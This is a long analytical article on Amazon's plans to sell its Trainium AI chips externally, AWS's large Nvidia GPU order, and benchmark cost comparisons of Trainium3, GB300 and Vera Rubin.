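Until now, companies could use Trainium only through AWS. Amazon's public position on selling the hardware changed over about six months.

In his 9 April letter, Jassy wrote that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies. On the 29 April call, he said there was a good chance of this within the next couple of years, but that Amazon would have to decide how many chips to hold back from existing customers. Ehsan writes that an AWS executive reportedly confirmed early talks with unnamed buyers in June. By 30 July, Jassy was describing active conversations with a growing number of customers who wanted Trainium outside Amazon's cloud.

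Jassy made a firm statement to investors on 29 October: "We believe we're going to have a very significant business selling chips externally." He said that sales would start in late 2027 but did not name a buyer, a price, a volume or a revenue target.

Amazon also has not said publicly which chip it will sell. Ehsan found no generation named in the announcement. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) write in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, an analysis from SemiAnalysis, that Jassy was referring to Trainium3. TechSpot expects both the Trainium3 line and its successor, Trainium4, to compete with Nvidia. Since Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027, Amazon could sell either one first.

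Amazon will at first sell buyers complete systems, according to TechSpot, drawing on a late-November Bloomberg feature. This makes sense for a newcomer, because a company that bought bare chips would have to design the boards, cooling and links around them, while a finished rack needs mainly power, cooling and a network connection. But Amazon designed its systems for buildings it controls, so a team under Nafea Bshara and Ron Diamant is testing Trainium in data centres that AWS did not build and checking whether it works with other kinds of networking equipment.

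Amazon is also building a sales operation. Peter DeSantis, the executive in charge of its chips and AI models, has brought back Mike Clayville to work out a sales strategy. Clayville helped to build AWS's business with large companies. Graviton may go on sale after Trainium. Amazon is preparing a real product, but it was still working out how to sell it a year before the planned launch.

#### What Amazon gains and gives up

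Jassy has told investors that a chip Amazon sells produces revenue as soon as it leaves the warehouse. He said the same chip in an AWS data centre can earn more revenue and cash, but over five or six years, and Amazon first has to provide the building and the power.

Quick payment has become more attractive as Amazon spends more than its operations bring in. Selling chips could also win customers that AWS can't serve, such as companies that want to keep their computing in their own data centres. The sales are almost pure gain if AWS has more chips than it has powered buildings to put them in, but if chips are scarcer, every rack sold is one that AWS can't rent to its own customers. Jassy's remarks suggest that chips are scarce. He said in April that customers would consume as many Trainium chips as Amazon could make, and in October that every advanced chip designer gets a limited allocation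 from the same manufacturer.

Jassy said Amazon would review the split between renting and selling its chips "probably every year". This puts Amazon at a disadvantage as a supplier, because it may cut the allocation each year, and a company considering building a data centre around Trainium will want to know that it can buy more of the same chips later. Nvidia is in a simpler position because it has no large cloud of its own to supply first. Jassy said that only two companies have both a large cloud and a chip strong enough to sell. Besides Amazon, he evidently meant Google, whose accelerator is called the TPU.

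External sales could eventually provide better evidence about Trainium than AWS's rental figures. AWS customers may rent Trainium merely because their data is already in AWS or because AWS has nothing else available, whereas a company with its own powered data centre can fill it with Nvidia's systems instead. By early December 2026 Amazon had not named any company buying Trainium for its own data centre.

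### Chips under a separate executive

In December 2025 Amazon moved Annapurna Labs into an organisation under DeSantis. Xie and colleagues explain that DeSantis reports directly to Jassy rather than to Matt Garman, the head of AWS, and that the chip unit now has its own profit-and-loss account.

 

Under the old arrangement, the head of AWS was responsible for both the chip unit and its only customer, AWS. That executive had little reason to sell Trainium to other companies, because some buyers might otherwise have rented it from AWS and others might be competing cloud companies. Now DeSantis can treat AWS as one of several customers, and Garman can fill AWS's data centres with whatever chips customers want to rent, including Nvidia's GPUs, without having to defend the chip unit's results. When the two disagree, for example over who gets scarce Trainium racks, Jassy decides.

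The arrangement also makes it easier for Amazon to both buy from Nvidia and compete with it. Garman's organisation can promise Nvidia large orders and customers a free choice of chips, while DeSantis's tries to win some of the same business. But the separation is only partial, because Annapurna works with Nvidia on links and memory for future chips, and both executives serve the same shareholders.

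Xie and colleagues trace the whole plan for external sales back to this reorganisation. The timing fits, since Jassy first raised the possibility in public about four months later. But strong demand for Trainium and Amazon's need for cash could have led to the same decision, and the reorganisation may have been a step in a plan Amazon already had.

Amazon was buying from chip companies and competing with them long before 2025. It has rented out its own Graviton CPUs alongside Intel's since 2018. Jassy writes that 98% of EC2's 1,000 largest customers now use Graviton, but he doesn't say how much of their work runs on it. According to TrendForce, Jassy said in 2025 that AWS had never relied on a single vendor for any major technology and would keep buying large volumes from Nvidia. AWS is also working with Cerebras, another AI chip designer, to offer faster inference through Bedrock.

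Investors still can't see how the chip unit performs on its own. Amazon reports results for North America, International and AWS, and it counts the rent from Trainium and Graviton under AWS. It doesn't publish the internal price AWS pays for a Trainium chip, which largely determines whether DeSantis's unit makes a profit.

Selling Trainium chips for use in other companies' data centres could increase AWS's purchases from Nvidia. Amazon has a limited supply of Trainium, so AWS would need other accelerators to fulfil its contracts with customers who can use either kind.

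## Three readings of the order

The August announcement shows that AWS wants many more Nvidia GPUs, but people disagree about what this means for Nvidia. Amazon says customers want more accelerators of every kind than the industry can supply, so GPUs and Trainium chips supplement each other. Others conclude that AWS can't do without Nvidia, even with a strong chip of its own. The opposing view, which draws on work by chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, is that Nvidia's hold on AWS is weakening even though its sales there are growing.

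These views overlap, since AWS could depend on Nvidia in 2027 and still depend on it less than it did in 2025. They differ most on what will happen once accelerators are no longer scarce. If Amazon is right, customers' preferences will decide the mix of chips. If AWS depends on Nvidia, it will keep buying GPUs even when it has Trainium chips to spare. If AWS is becoming less dependent on Nvidia, it will cut its GPU orders before it cuts back on Trainium.

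### Amazon's case: customers want both

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said in an August statement printed by IT-Online that customers "want the freedom to choose the best tools for their AI workloads", and that AWS had invested heavily to become the best place to run Nvidia's technology.

The argument depends on accelerators being scarce. If AWS can rent out every accelerator it gets, buying another GPU doesn't mean installing one fewer Trainium chip. Andy Jassy has said that customers would take as many Trainium chips as Amazon could make. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on the day of the announcement, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that Nvidia's chips were fully used in every cloud it supplied. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least until the end of Nvidia's 2028 financial year, in January 2028.

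Both companies benefit from saying so, but AWS's two price rises for reserved GPUs in 2026 suggest that the shortage is real.

Buying from Nvidia may also be the only way for AWS to get enough scarce parts. Amazon can build only as many Trainium chips as its suppliers' allocations allow, while a finished GPU comes with memory that Nvidia has already secured. Nvidia's commitments for supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, according to *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"…메모리 병목에도 AI 수요 자신* (권 and 황, 2026), a Korean report on the call. Most of the increase was for memory over the next several years. While memory is short, Amazon would have a reason to buy GPUs even if it preferred Trainium for every job. But its GPU orders also help pay for the memory that Nvidia buys in competition with Amazon.

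When electricity is the limit, running more GPUs leaves less power for Trainium. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the call that companies often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. If AWS runs short of powered buildings before it runs short of chips, it will have to choose between GPUs and Trainium.

Amazon's point about customer choice is also only partly right, since Amazon usually picks the chip for Bedrock customers. In his December keynote, quoted by Haranas, Garman said people run Nvidia workloads on AWS for its Nitro security, its own networking, and the convenience of having GPUs next to the data and programs they already keep there. These are reasons to rent an Nvidia GPU from AWS rather than another cloud company. They suggest that many customers choose Nvidia first and a cloud second, in which case AWS would lose some of them if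 it offered only Trainium.

### The case that AWS can't do without Nvidia

Amazon has designed AI accelerators for years and has a strong financial reason to use them, but in just over five months it went from a plan for 1 million Nvidia GPUs to a total of 3 million. ServerNews, relaying Bloomberg, took the August order as a sign that Amazon still intends to use Nvidia's products despite having competitive chips of its own. It added that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all develop accelerators and are among Nvidia's largest customers. A German investor article, *Amazon-Aktie* (2026), asked in its headline whether Trainium was "capitulating".

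Huang said in Amazon's announcement that the expansion "reflects customers' demand for NVIDIA's platform on AWS". This is a stronger claim than Amazon's, because it means customers want Nvidia specifically rather than just any accelerator.

Kress also made the order sound closer to delivery than Amazon had. She said that AWS "is deploying" the 2 million GPUs from that quarter through the second quarter of Nvidia's 2029 financial year, or roughly from August 2026 to July 2028. Amazon gave the period as 2027 and 2028. The dates most likely differ because Nvidia counts GPUs when it ships them and Amazon counts them when they go into service, some months later. If so, Nvidia may have shipped some of the 2 million before December 2026. Kress also said that every major cloud company had placed purchase orders for Rubin systems. That must include AWS, though she didn't say how many it had ordered.

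#### Huang's argument about custom chips

None of the eight analysts who asked questions on the call mentioned AWS or Trainium. Vivek Arya of Bank of America came closest when he asked why Nvidia invests in AI developers that are designing their own chips. He cited OpenAI, which had just said its Jalapeño chip outperformed Blackwell.

Huang replied that many custom chips are made only for inference and for "one cloud or one service", while Nvidia's systems handle every stage of AI work and are available in every cloud. He had said earlier in the call that this matters to buyers because a gigawatt of data centre capacity now costs about $60 billion, twice what it cost five years ago, and the equipment needs to earn money for years. Nobody knows what kinds of model will be common in those years, so a chip that can prepare data, train models and run agents, whatever the model's design, is less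 likely to end up idle. On this view, a GPU can be the safer purchase even if a custom chip is cheaper for today's work.

Huang's description of custom chips doesn't fit Trainium very well. Customers use Trainium for training as well as inference, and Amazon plans to sell it outside its own cloud from late 2027. Flexibility also matters less to AWS for chips it has already rented out for five years or more. Huang's argument is stronger for capacity AWS rents to thousands of smaller customers, whose needs it can't predict.

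OpenAI's commitments are more direct evidence. OpenAI is one of Trainium's two largest customers and has committed to about 2 gigawatts, but Kress put its existing and planned Nvidia commitments at about 12 gigawatts. It has therefore planned for about six times as much Nvidia capacity as Trainium capacity, though much of the Nvidia capacity will be outside AWS.

Nvidia's money probably contributed to that ratio. Nvidia has invested in AI developers, and Gerut (2026) reports in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* that Nvidia disclosed up to $108.5 billion of guarantees, mostly to support a data centre site in Ohio that OpenAI will use. OpenAI's preference for Nvidia is therefore open to the same doubt as Anthropic's preference for Trainium, because each supplier also helps finance its customer.

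AWS's order is better evidence on this point. Kress said AI developers relying on Nvidia's financial support would make up roughly a quarter of its business in the coming year. Amazon isn't one of them, so Nvidia hasn't had to lend to or invest in Amazon to win the order.

### Nvidia's forecast and the market's reaction

Kress's forecast of 70% growth, made on the same call, covers the financial year from late January 2027 to late January 2028. Nvidia had never forecast so far ahead. According to Gerut, analysts had expected revenue of about $570 billion, and the new forecast implied $690 billion to $700 billion. Kress said that customers' plans pointed to 100% growth, and that the 70% reflected what Nvidia could supply.

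This is strong evidence of demand for Nvidia's products in general, but much weaker evidence about AWS. Kress's figures allow a rough estimate of the AWS order's contribution. She said Rubin systems bring Nvidia about $40 billion per gigawatt, and a 4.25-gigawatt site would hold about 1.5 million GPUs. That is roughly $113,000 per GPU, including the CPUs, networking and other equipment Nvidia sells with it. If Nvidia ships the 2 million GPUs evenly over two years, about 1 million fall in the 2028 financial year and bring in $113 billion, or about a sixth of the forecast revenue. The real figure is probably lower, because AWS uses its own equipment for much of its networking and some of the GPUs will be from the cheaper Blackwell Ultra generation.

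The forecast doesn't clearly show Nvidia gaining a larger share of large cloud companies' spending either. Kress expected the five largest to raise their capital spending by about 63%, from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, so Nvidia's revenue would grow only slightly faster than these customers' budgets.

Much of the growth could also come from selling more expensive systems. Nvidia earns $25 billion per gigawatt from Blackwell and $40 billion from Rubin, so replacing Blackwell with Rubin raises revenue by 60% for the same data-centre capacity. The effect on growth in the 2028 financial year will be smaller, because Nvidia was already selling some Rubin systems the year before.

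#### Share prices and analysts

Nvidia's share price fell for seven trading days in a row from 14 to 24 August, and dropped 1.59% on 26 August before the results. Fortune (2026) reports that it slipped again after the results, then rose more than 5% in after-hours trading during the earnings call. 凤凰网's *亚马逊将加购200万块英伟达GPU 黄仁勋称需求超所有预测* (2026) attributes the rise to the AWS order and the growth forecast.

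The forecast was probably the main cause. It exceeded expectations for a single year by more than $100 billion, about as much as the whole AWS order might bring in over the same period. Investors also already expected AWS to buy many GPUs. But Kress announced the order and the forecast within minutes of each other, so it is impossible to separate their effects on the share price.

Analysts' comments that week were mostly about Nvidia as a whole. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives told Fortune (2026) that Nvidia had "a masterpiece quarter with stunning guidance". Melissa Otto, head of Visible Alpha research at S&P Global, told Gerut that the 70% forecast was what had impressed the market. Both remarks were about Nvidia's growth, and neither addressed whether AWS could replace GPUs with Trainium.

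Analysts on the call did raise related worries. CJ Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald said there was "tremendous investor focus" on Nvidia's share of inference, where custom chips are the strongest alternative. Huang answered that AI work was becoming more complicated and that this favoured Nvidia, but he gave no figure for its share.

### A new chief executive at Nvidia

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, and that Kress would be interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer. Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

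The resignation was unrelated to AWS. *What we know about Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim CEO* (Scribner, 2026) says it followed a New York Times article reporting that Huang had had an affair with an employee who worked under him. Days earlier, Huang had admitted to an affair with a former executive of a company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia's products.

Nvidia's shares fell 12% to 14% at the start of trading on 12 November but were down only about 4% by midday, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Five days later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and above the $108 billion it had forecast in August. It has hired the search firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a permanent CEO, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Retains Heidrick & Struggles to Lead Permanent CEO Search* (2026),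 but had not named one by 18 November.

The change probably matters little for GPUs that AWS will receive in 2027, since Nvidia has already designed most of them and ordered parts. Kress also presented the AWS order and the 70% forecast, and Jones said that the board expected no interruption to customer commitments or product plans. The risk is greater for later generations. Huang was closely involved in technical decisions and had dozens of direct reports, while Kress's career has been in finance. If Nvidia's pace slowed, Trainium would have more time to catch up, but the results so far show no sign of this.

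### The case that Nvidia's hold is loosening

Nvidia can sell more chips to AWS every year and still supply a shrinking share of its computing power. Suppose AWS installs 100 units of computing power from Nvidia and 50 from Trainium one year, then 150 of each the next. Nvidia's sales would grow by half, but its share of the new capacity would fall from two-thirds to one-half. The number of Nvidia GPUs therefore doesn't show whether Nvidia's share is rising or falling without a similar count for Trainium.

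SemiAnalysis has become more confident in Amazon's chips. In December 2024, it wrote that Amazon was on a path to "eventually" providing competitive ones. A year later, it called Trainium3 a potential challenger. In December 2026, Xie and colleagues wrote that Amazon "has finally proven itself", because Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 on SemiAnalysis's inference benchmark.

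Xie and colleagues also argue that Nvidia and other chip sellers charge such high markups that Amazon has a large opportunity to undercut them. They quote Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who said "your margin is my opportunity." They apply this to selling Trainium to other companies, but it applies equally to AWS's own chip purchases, because AWS pays Nvidia's markup on every GPU it buys.

Nvidia's accounts show roughly how large its markup is. In the quarter to July 2026 its gross margin was 75%, so of every $100 customers paid, $25 went on producing the goods. Research, salaries and other running costs took about $9 more, which left $66 of operating profit. If Amazon could make an equally good chip for the same production cost, it could spend several times as much on development per chip as Nvidia does and still save money. Amazon loses part of that advantage because it makes fewer chips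 than Nvidia and so has fewer over which to spread its development costs.

AWS also had a competitive reason to want its own chip. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that AWS was struggling to extend its strength in ordinary cloud computing to AI, and that Microsoft had overtaken it in new cloud revenue each quarter. Customers have little reason to prefer one cloud company over another when they all rent out the same Nvidia GPUs, and Trainium gives AWS a chip its competitors don't have.

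#### Trainium as a bargaining tool

Even if AWS keeps buying from Nvidia, a good chip of its own could help it get a better price. Suppose a GPU costs AWS $50,000 and enough Trainium hardware to do the same work costs $35,000. AWS would then have no reason to pay more than $35,000 for a GPU to do work that could run on either, so Nvidia would have to lower its price or lose the sale.

This threat works only if AWS can get the extra Trainium chips. As long as Amazon is renting out every Trainium chip it can make, refusing a GPU means going without an accelerator and losing the rent. At the summer 2026 price of $14.04 an hour, a B300 rented around the clock brings in about $123,000 a year. AWS has to pay for power, buildings and other equipment out of that, and large customers probably pay less, but AWS could still afford to pay Nvidia far more than $35,000. In a shortage, the most Nvidia can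 charge depends much more on the rent AWS would lose than on the cost of Trainium.

Nvidia's pricing fits this account, because a supplier would find it difficult to raise prices if its largest customers could easily go elsewhere. Kress said that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of the 2028 financial year, just as Amazon's period for deploying the 2 million GPUs begins.

She also forecast that the gross margin would fall to between 72% and 73% that year, because memory had become much more expensive. The margin could fall that far even if customers paid all of the extra cost. If a product sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, and both figures rise by $3.50, Nvidia still earns $75 on it, but that is now 72.5% of the price. The expected fall therefore doesn't show that customers are resisting higher prices or that Trainium has weakened Nvidia.

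There are slight signs that buyers have bargaining power. Kress said Nvidia was now taking longer to collect payment because it had given some financially strong customers more time to pay for large purchases spread over several quarters. AWS's order fits that description, but Nvidia didn't name the customers. AWS may also have negotiated a discount, which neither company would have reason to publish.

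#### Slower growth among the largest customers

Another possible sign of loosening is that Nvidia's sales to large cloud companies are growing more slowly than its other data-centre sales. In the quarter to July 2026, sales to large cloud companies rose 13% from the previous quarter to $49 billion. Sales to everyone else, including smaller cloud companies, businesses and governments, rose 25% to $40 billion. The largest cloud companies are the customers best able to design their own chips. Huang said that the others "don't buy custom chips" because they need someone to supply a complete system.

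One quarter is weak evidence, though. Kress expected growth in sales to the large cloud companies to speed up again starting in the last quarter of the financial year, as Rubin became more plentiful, and some of Nvidia's other sales go to smaller cloud companies that rent extra capacity to the large ones. Nvidia's published growth rates also imply that its sales to large cloud companies roughly doubled over the year, so if custom chips are taking business from Nvidia there, they have so far only slowed its growth.

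Techstrong IT describes a balancing act in which the large cloud companies build their own chips to control costs and depend less on Nvidia, while still buying enormous numbers of its processors. That is a fair description of AWS, but it leaves open whether AWS is shifting toward its own chips or toward Nvidia's.

### Where the disagreement can be tested

Cost is the most direct test. If Trainium does the same work for less money than the Nvidia systems AWS can buy at the same time, AWS has a reason to use it wherever customers allow. The SemiAnalysis result favours Trainium3 over the GB300, but many of the GPUs in the August order will be newer and faster than the GB300. If Rubin has restored Nvidia's lead, AWS may be buying GPUs because they are the better product and not only because it is short of chips.

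Many developers have written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a cheaper chip is no use to a customer whose programs won't run on it. Huang's case for Nvidia relies heavily on CUDA's widespread use. AWS's dependence on Nvidia therefore varies with how many of its customers run their own CUDA programs.

Nvidia may also earn money from Amazon's own systems, through NVLink Fusion in Trainium4 and perhaps through its custom memory. When the companies announced the NVLink plan in December 2025, Huang said in an Nvidia statement that they were "unifying our scale-up architecture with AWS's custom silicon". If future Trainium systems need Nvidia's links or memory, replacing GPUs with Trainium would reduce Nvidia's sales to AWS but not end its influence there. The arrangement gives Nvidia much less protection if Amazon can easily switch to other suppliers for those parts.

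Three million Nvidia GPUs could be most of AWS's new AI capacity or less than half of it, depending on how many Trainium chips Amazon makes, how many of those it sells to other companies, and how much work each kind of chip can do.

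## Cost and speed of Trainium compared with Nvidia's systems

In SemiAnalysis's test of November 2026, Trainium3 did about twice as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Trainium3 has half the GB300's memory and is far slower at arithmetic, so most of its advantage must come from its lower price. Nvidia's newer Rubin did better than Trainium3 in the same test.

### The three chips on paper

AI chips can store each number in a model in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but take up less memory, and many chips can multiply them faster. FP8 and FP4 are the common 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

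Chip makers also quote two kinds of speed. The "dense" speed counts every multiplication, while the "sparse" speed applies only when the chip can skip some of them because the model has zeros in suitable places. Few models meet that condition, so the table gives dense speeds. A petaflop is 1,000 teraflops.

| | Trainium3 | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed per chip | 2.5 petaflops (assumed equal to FP8) | 15 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
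| FP8 speed per chip | 2.5 petaflops | 5 petaflops | 17.5 petaflops |
| Memory per chip | 144 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 4.9 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Chips in one linked system | Up to 144 | 72 | 72 |
| FP8 speed of the system | 363 petaflops | 360 petaflops | 1,260 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth of the system | 706 TB/s | 576 TB/s | About 1,400 TB/s |
| Owner's cost per chip-hour | $1.05 | $2.31 | About $3.20 (rough estimate, explained below) |

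AWS's figures for Trainium3 appear in EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). The Rubin figures are from NVIDIA's specification sheet. The GB300 figures are from *NVIDIA GB300*, a data sheet from the server maker SuperX. It lists a sparse FP8 speed of 10 petaflops, twice the dense speed.

One Trainium3 has half the FP8 speed of a GB300 and 61% of its memory bandwidth. The GB300 is about six times as fast in FP4. Amazon makes up much of the difference by linking 144 chips in a full UltraServer, twice as many as in a GB300 rack. The UltraServer has as much memory as the rack (20.7 terabytes), nearly the same FP8 speed and 23% more memory bandwidth.

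According to Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025), a new Amazon switch doubles the bandwidth between chips inside the UltraServer. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* puts the delay between chips at just under 10 microseconds.

Rubin is well ahead of both. Its rack has half as many chips as a Trainium3 UltraServer, but about three and a half times the FP8 speed and twice the bandwidth.

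### What the chips cost

SemiAnalysis has estimated the price of a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000, compared with about $53,000 for a GB200, the GB300's predecessor. The GB200 figure presumably covers one GPU and its share of the rack, which would put the price of a 72-GPU rack at about $3.8 million.

SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* puts the total cost of ownership for a very large cloud company at $2.31 an hour for a GB300 and $1.86 for a GB200, based on a July 2026 price survey and the firm's own cost model. It uses $1.05 an hour for Trainium3.

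Spread over the 43,800 hours in five years, ignoring interest, the GB200's $53,000 purchase price comes to about $1.21 an hour, which leaves 65 cents of its $1.86 hourly cost for everything else. The Trainium3's $22,500 price comes to about 51 cents an hour, which leaves 54 cents of its $1.05. Power and housing therefore cost roughly the same for both chips, and the purchase price accounts for about 70 cents of the 81-cent difference.

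The revenue figures that Colette Kress gave in August imply a price of about $113,000 per Rubin GPU, including networking. Spread over five years, that is $2.58 an hour, and adding the same 65 cents for other costs gives about $3.20. The true figure could be lower, because AWS uses some of its own networking equipment, or higher, because a Rubin GPU needs more power.

Dividing each hourly cost by what the chip offers shows which kinds of work favour which chip:

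| Hourly cost of | Trainium3 | GB300 | Vera Rubin (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte a second of memory bandwidth | $0.21 | $0.29 | $0.17 |
| 100 gigabytes of memory | $0.73 | $0.80 | $1.11 |
| 1 petaflop of FP8 | $0.42 | $0.46 | $0.18 |
| 1 petaflop of FP4 | $0.42 | $0.15 | $0.09 |

Trainium3 is about a quarter cheaper than the GB300 for memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a model generates its answer, but the GB300 is far cheaper for FP4 arithmetic. On these figures, Rubin is cheaper than Trainium3 for everything except memory capacity. It would remain cheaper for bandwidth at prices up to $4.11 an hour.

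These are all costs to the owner, and customers pay much more. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts a B300 at $2.26 an hour, while AWS charged $14.04 an hour to reserve one in the summer of 2026. Amazon saves $1.26 an hour by running a Trainium3 instead of a GB300, and it keeps that saving unless it lowers the rent.

### How the AgentX test works

SemiAnalysis launched AgentX in August 2026 as part of InferenceX, its collection of inference tests. Its older tests sent single requests of a fixed size, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, but a coding agent sends many requests in a row. Each one repeats nearly all of the conversation so far and adds a little, such as the output of a program the agent has just run.

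AgentX replays recorded sessions of this kind. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) write in *AgentX* that SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the dataset and then published it. More than 95% of the input is text the system has already processed, so a good system stores and reuses the intermediate results.

The first dataset came from 393 sessions that users shared from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026). In about 44% of the sessions, the agent started other agents to help it.

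The chips in the Trainium3 comparison ran GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. They ran it in FP4 with vLLM, an open-source program for serving models.

Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November and had good reason to tune its entry for the test. SemiAnalysis runs GB300s in its own test fleet, mostly with the settings that vLLM and a similar project, SGLang, recommend to everyone. The GB300 results are therefore meant to be close to what an ordinary customer would get, though Nvidia engineers also contributed to AgentX. SemiAnalysis checks the accuracy of the model's answers at every setting and publishes its logs, so neither company could easily gain speed by letting the answers get worse.

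The main chart plots tokens per dollar of total cost against the output speed each user gets. Larger batches increase tokens per dollar but slow each user's output, so a fair comparison has to hold the user's speed fixed. AgentX uses the 90th percentile, the speed that nine users in ten get or exceed. It also measures the time to first token, the wait before any output appears.

### What SemiAnalysis found

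Trainium3 did more work per dollar than the GB300 at every speed on the chart. The table lists the four speeds that Faisal reports. The last column removes the difference in cost by multiplying each result by $1.05 ÷ $2.31.

| Speed for each user | Trainium3's work per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Trainium3's work per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 tokens a second | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
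| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

The GB300 costs 2.2 times as much per hour as Trainium3. EconoTimes reports a 4% speed lead for Trainium3, which raises its advantage in performance per dollar to about 2.29 times, in line with the best result of 2.28. At the other three speeds in the table, Trainium3 was slightly slower than the GB300, so its advantage there came entirely from its lower hourly cost.

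Cost doesn't explain how one Trainium3 kept up with one GB300. If bandwidth had been the only limit, the Trainium3 should have done about 61% as much work as the GB300. In a December 2025 note quoted by Futuriom, Blayne Curtis, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, wrote that Trainium3's "overall performance still trails other solutions", as its specifications suggest.

SemiAnalysis credits Amazon's engineering for part of Trainium's advantage, which it says is "not purely due to Amazon's ultra low cost supply chain" (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026, *AWS Challenger*). The firm measured individual parts of the chip and found that Trainium3 can use its full memory bandwidth even when it fetches data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs can't do. Amazon's Annapurna engineers helped SemiAnalysis understand the design and validate these measurements.

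Amazon also spread the model over many chips. GLM is a mixture-of-experts model, so it contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves each chip with fewer parameters to store and read, but the chips have to exchange more data. Fast links among up to 144 chips therefore suit this method well.

The other possibility is that the GB300 was using its hardware inefficiently, which Nvidia can fix with better software. Nvidia has a record of responding to unwelcome results. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), an article on Google's TPU results published three weeks before Amazon's, reports a counter-submission from Nvidia. Software for AgentX is also changing quickly. By late August, developers had used the test to guide more than 70 improvements to the open-source programs that serve models.

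Better software for the GB300 would probably narrow Trainium3's lead but not remove it. Even if the GB300 used its bandwidth as fully as Trainium3 does, its higher cost per unit of bandwidth would make bandwidth-limited work about 35% more expensive than on Trainium3.

The result also covers only one model and one kind of work, and SemiAnalysis labels it an "official preview" that may change as the firm continues to validate the data. The GB300 is not always Nvidia's best value. On the same workload, SemiAnalysis shows the older GB200 producing a million tokens for 4.2 cents at one speed, against 4.5 cents for the GB300.

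#### The wait for the first token

At the best-performing setting, Trainium3 returned the first token within 4.5 seconds for 90% of requests, compared with 1.8 seconds for the GB300.

The delay matters for agents because their answers are short. At 250 tokens a second, the median answer of 444 tokens takes 1.8 seconds to write. Including the longer wait before writing starts, the complete answer takes 6.3 seconds on Trainium3 and 3.6 on the GB300. An agent making 100 requests one after another would take about four and a half minutes longer on Trainium3 if every request waited that long, though most would wait less.

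Chen and colleagues say that Trainium3 is competitive on the total time to finish a request but that its time to first token needs to improve. The chip's weak FP4 arithmetic is a likely cause, since it has to process the new part of the prompt before it can produce the first token.

The wait for the first token also depends heavily on how many users share the system. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes a different test, in which a Vera Rubin system handling five requests at once returned the first token within about 0.2 seconds for 90% of requests. With 1,536 requests at once, that time rose to 9.2 seconds. Amazon could shorten the wait on Trainium3 by putting fewer users on each system, but it would then get fewer tokens for its money.

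### Nvidia's margin and the effect of a price cut

Nvidia's gross margin is large enough to account for the whole difference in purchase price between a GB200 and a Trainium3. A GB200 costs $53,000, which is $28,000 to $33,000 more than a Trainium3, and a 75% margin on that price is about $40,000. Some of the $53,000 probably goes to the companies that assemble the racks, but even if Nvidia received only four-fifths of it, its gross profit would be about $32,000.

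Faisal reports that SemiAnalysis found both Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium delivering 1.2 to 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GPUs. The two chips have different designs, but neither company pays Nvidia's margin on its own chips.

A price cut would have to be enormous to bring the GB300 level with Trainium3 in this test. Suppose 65 cents of the GB300's $2.31 an hour is for power, housing and other costs, as with the GB200, and the remaining $1.66 is for equipment. These are the effects of different cuts at 250 tokens a second, where Trainium3 did best:

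| Cut in the GB300's price | GB300 cost per hour | Trainium3's remaining advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.31 | 2.28 times |
| 20% | $1.98 | 1.95 times |
| 50% | $1.48 | 1.46 times |
| 78% | $1.01 | None |

A 78% cut would take the price below Nvidia's production cost. At 140 tokens a second, where Trainium3's lead was smallest, a 69% cut would be enough, but Nvidia would still lose money after research and other running costs. Even halving the price would reduce its operating profit from $66 to $16 on equipment originally priced at $100.

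Nvidia has no reason to lower its prices while it can sell every GPU it makes. Its better response to Trainium is to sell a much faster chip, so that customers get more computing for the high price.

### Where Vera Rubin stands

Chen and colleagues found that, at every speed, Trainium3 offered more performance per dollar than any other accelerator in AgentX except Vera Rubin. According to Faisal, Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3, based on Nvidia's own numbers on SemiAnalysis's dashboard.

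AWS claims much smaller gains. Garman said the Rubin UltraServers have 2.5 times the inference performance of the GB300 systems and nearly twice the training performance. At $3.20 an hour, a Rubin GPU would have to be about 2.7 to 3.2 times as fast as the GB300 in AgentX to match Trainium3's work per dollar. If AWS's inference figure of 2.5 applied to that test, Trainium3 would do slightly more work per dollar.

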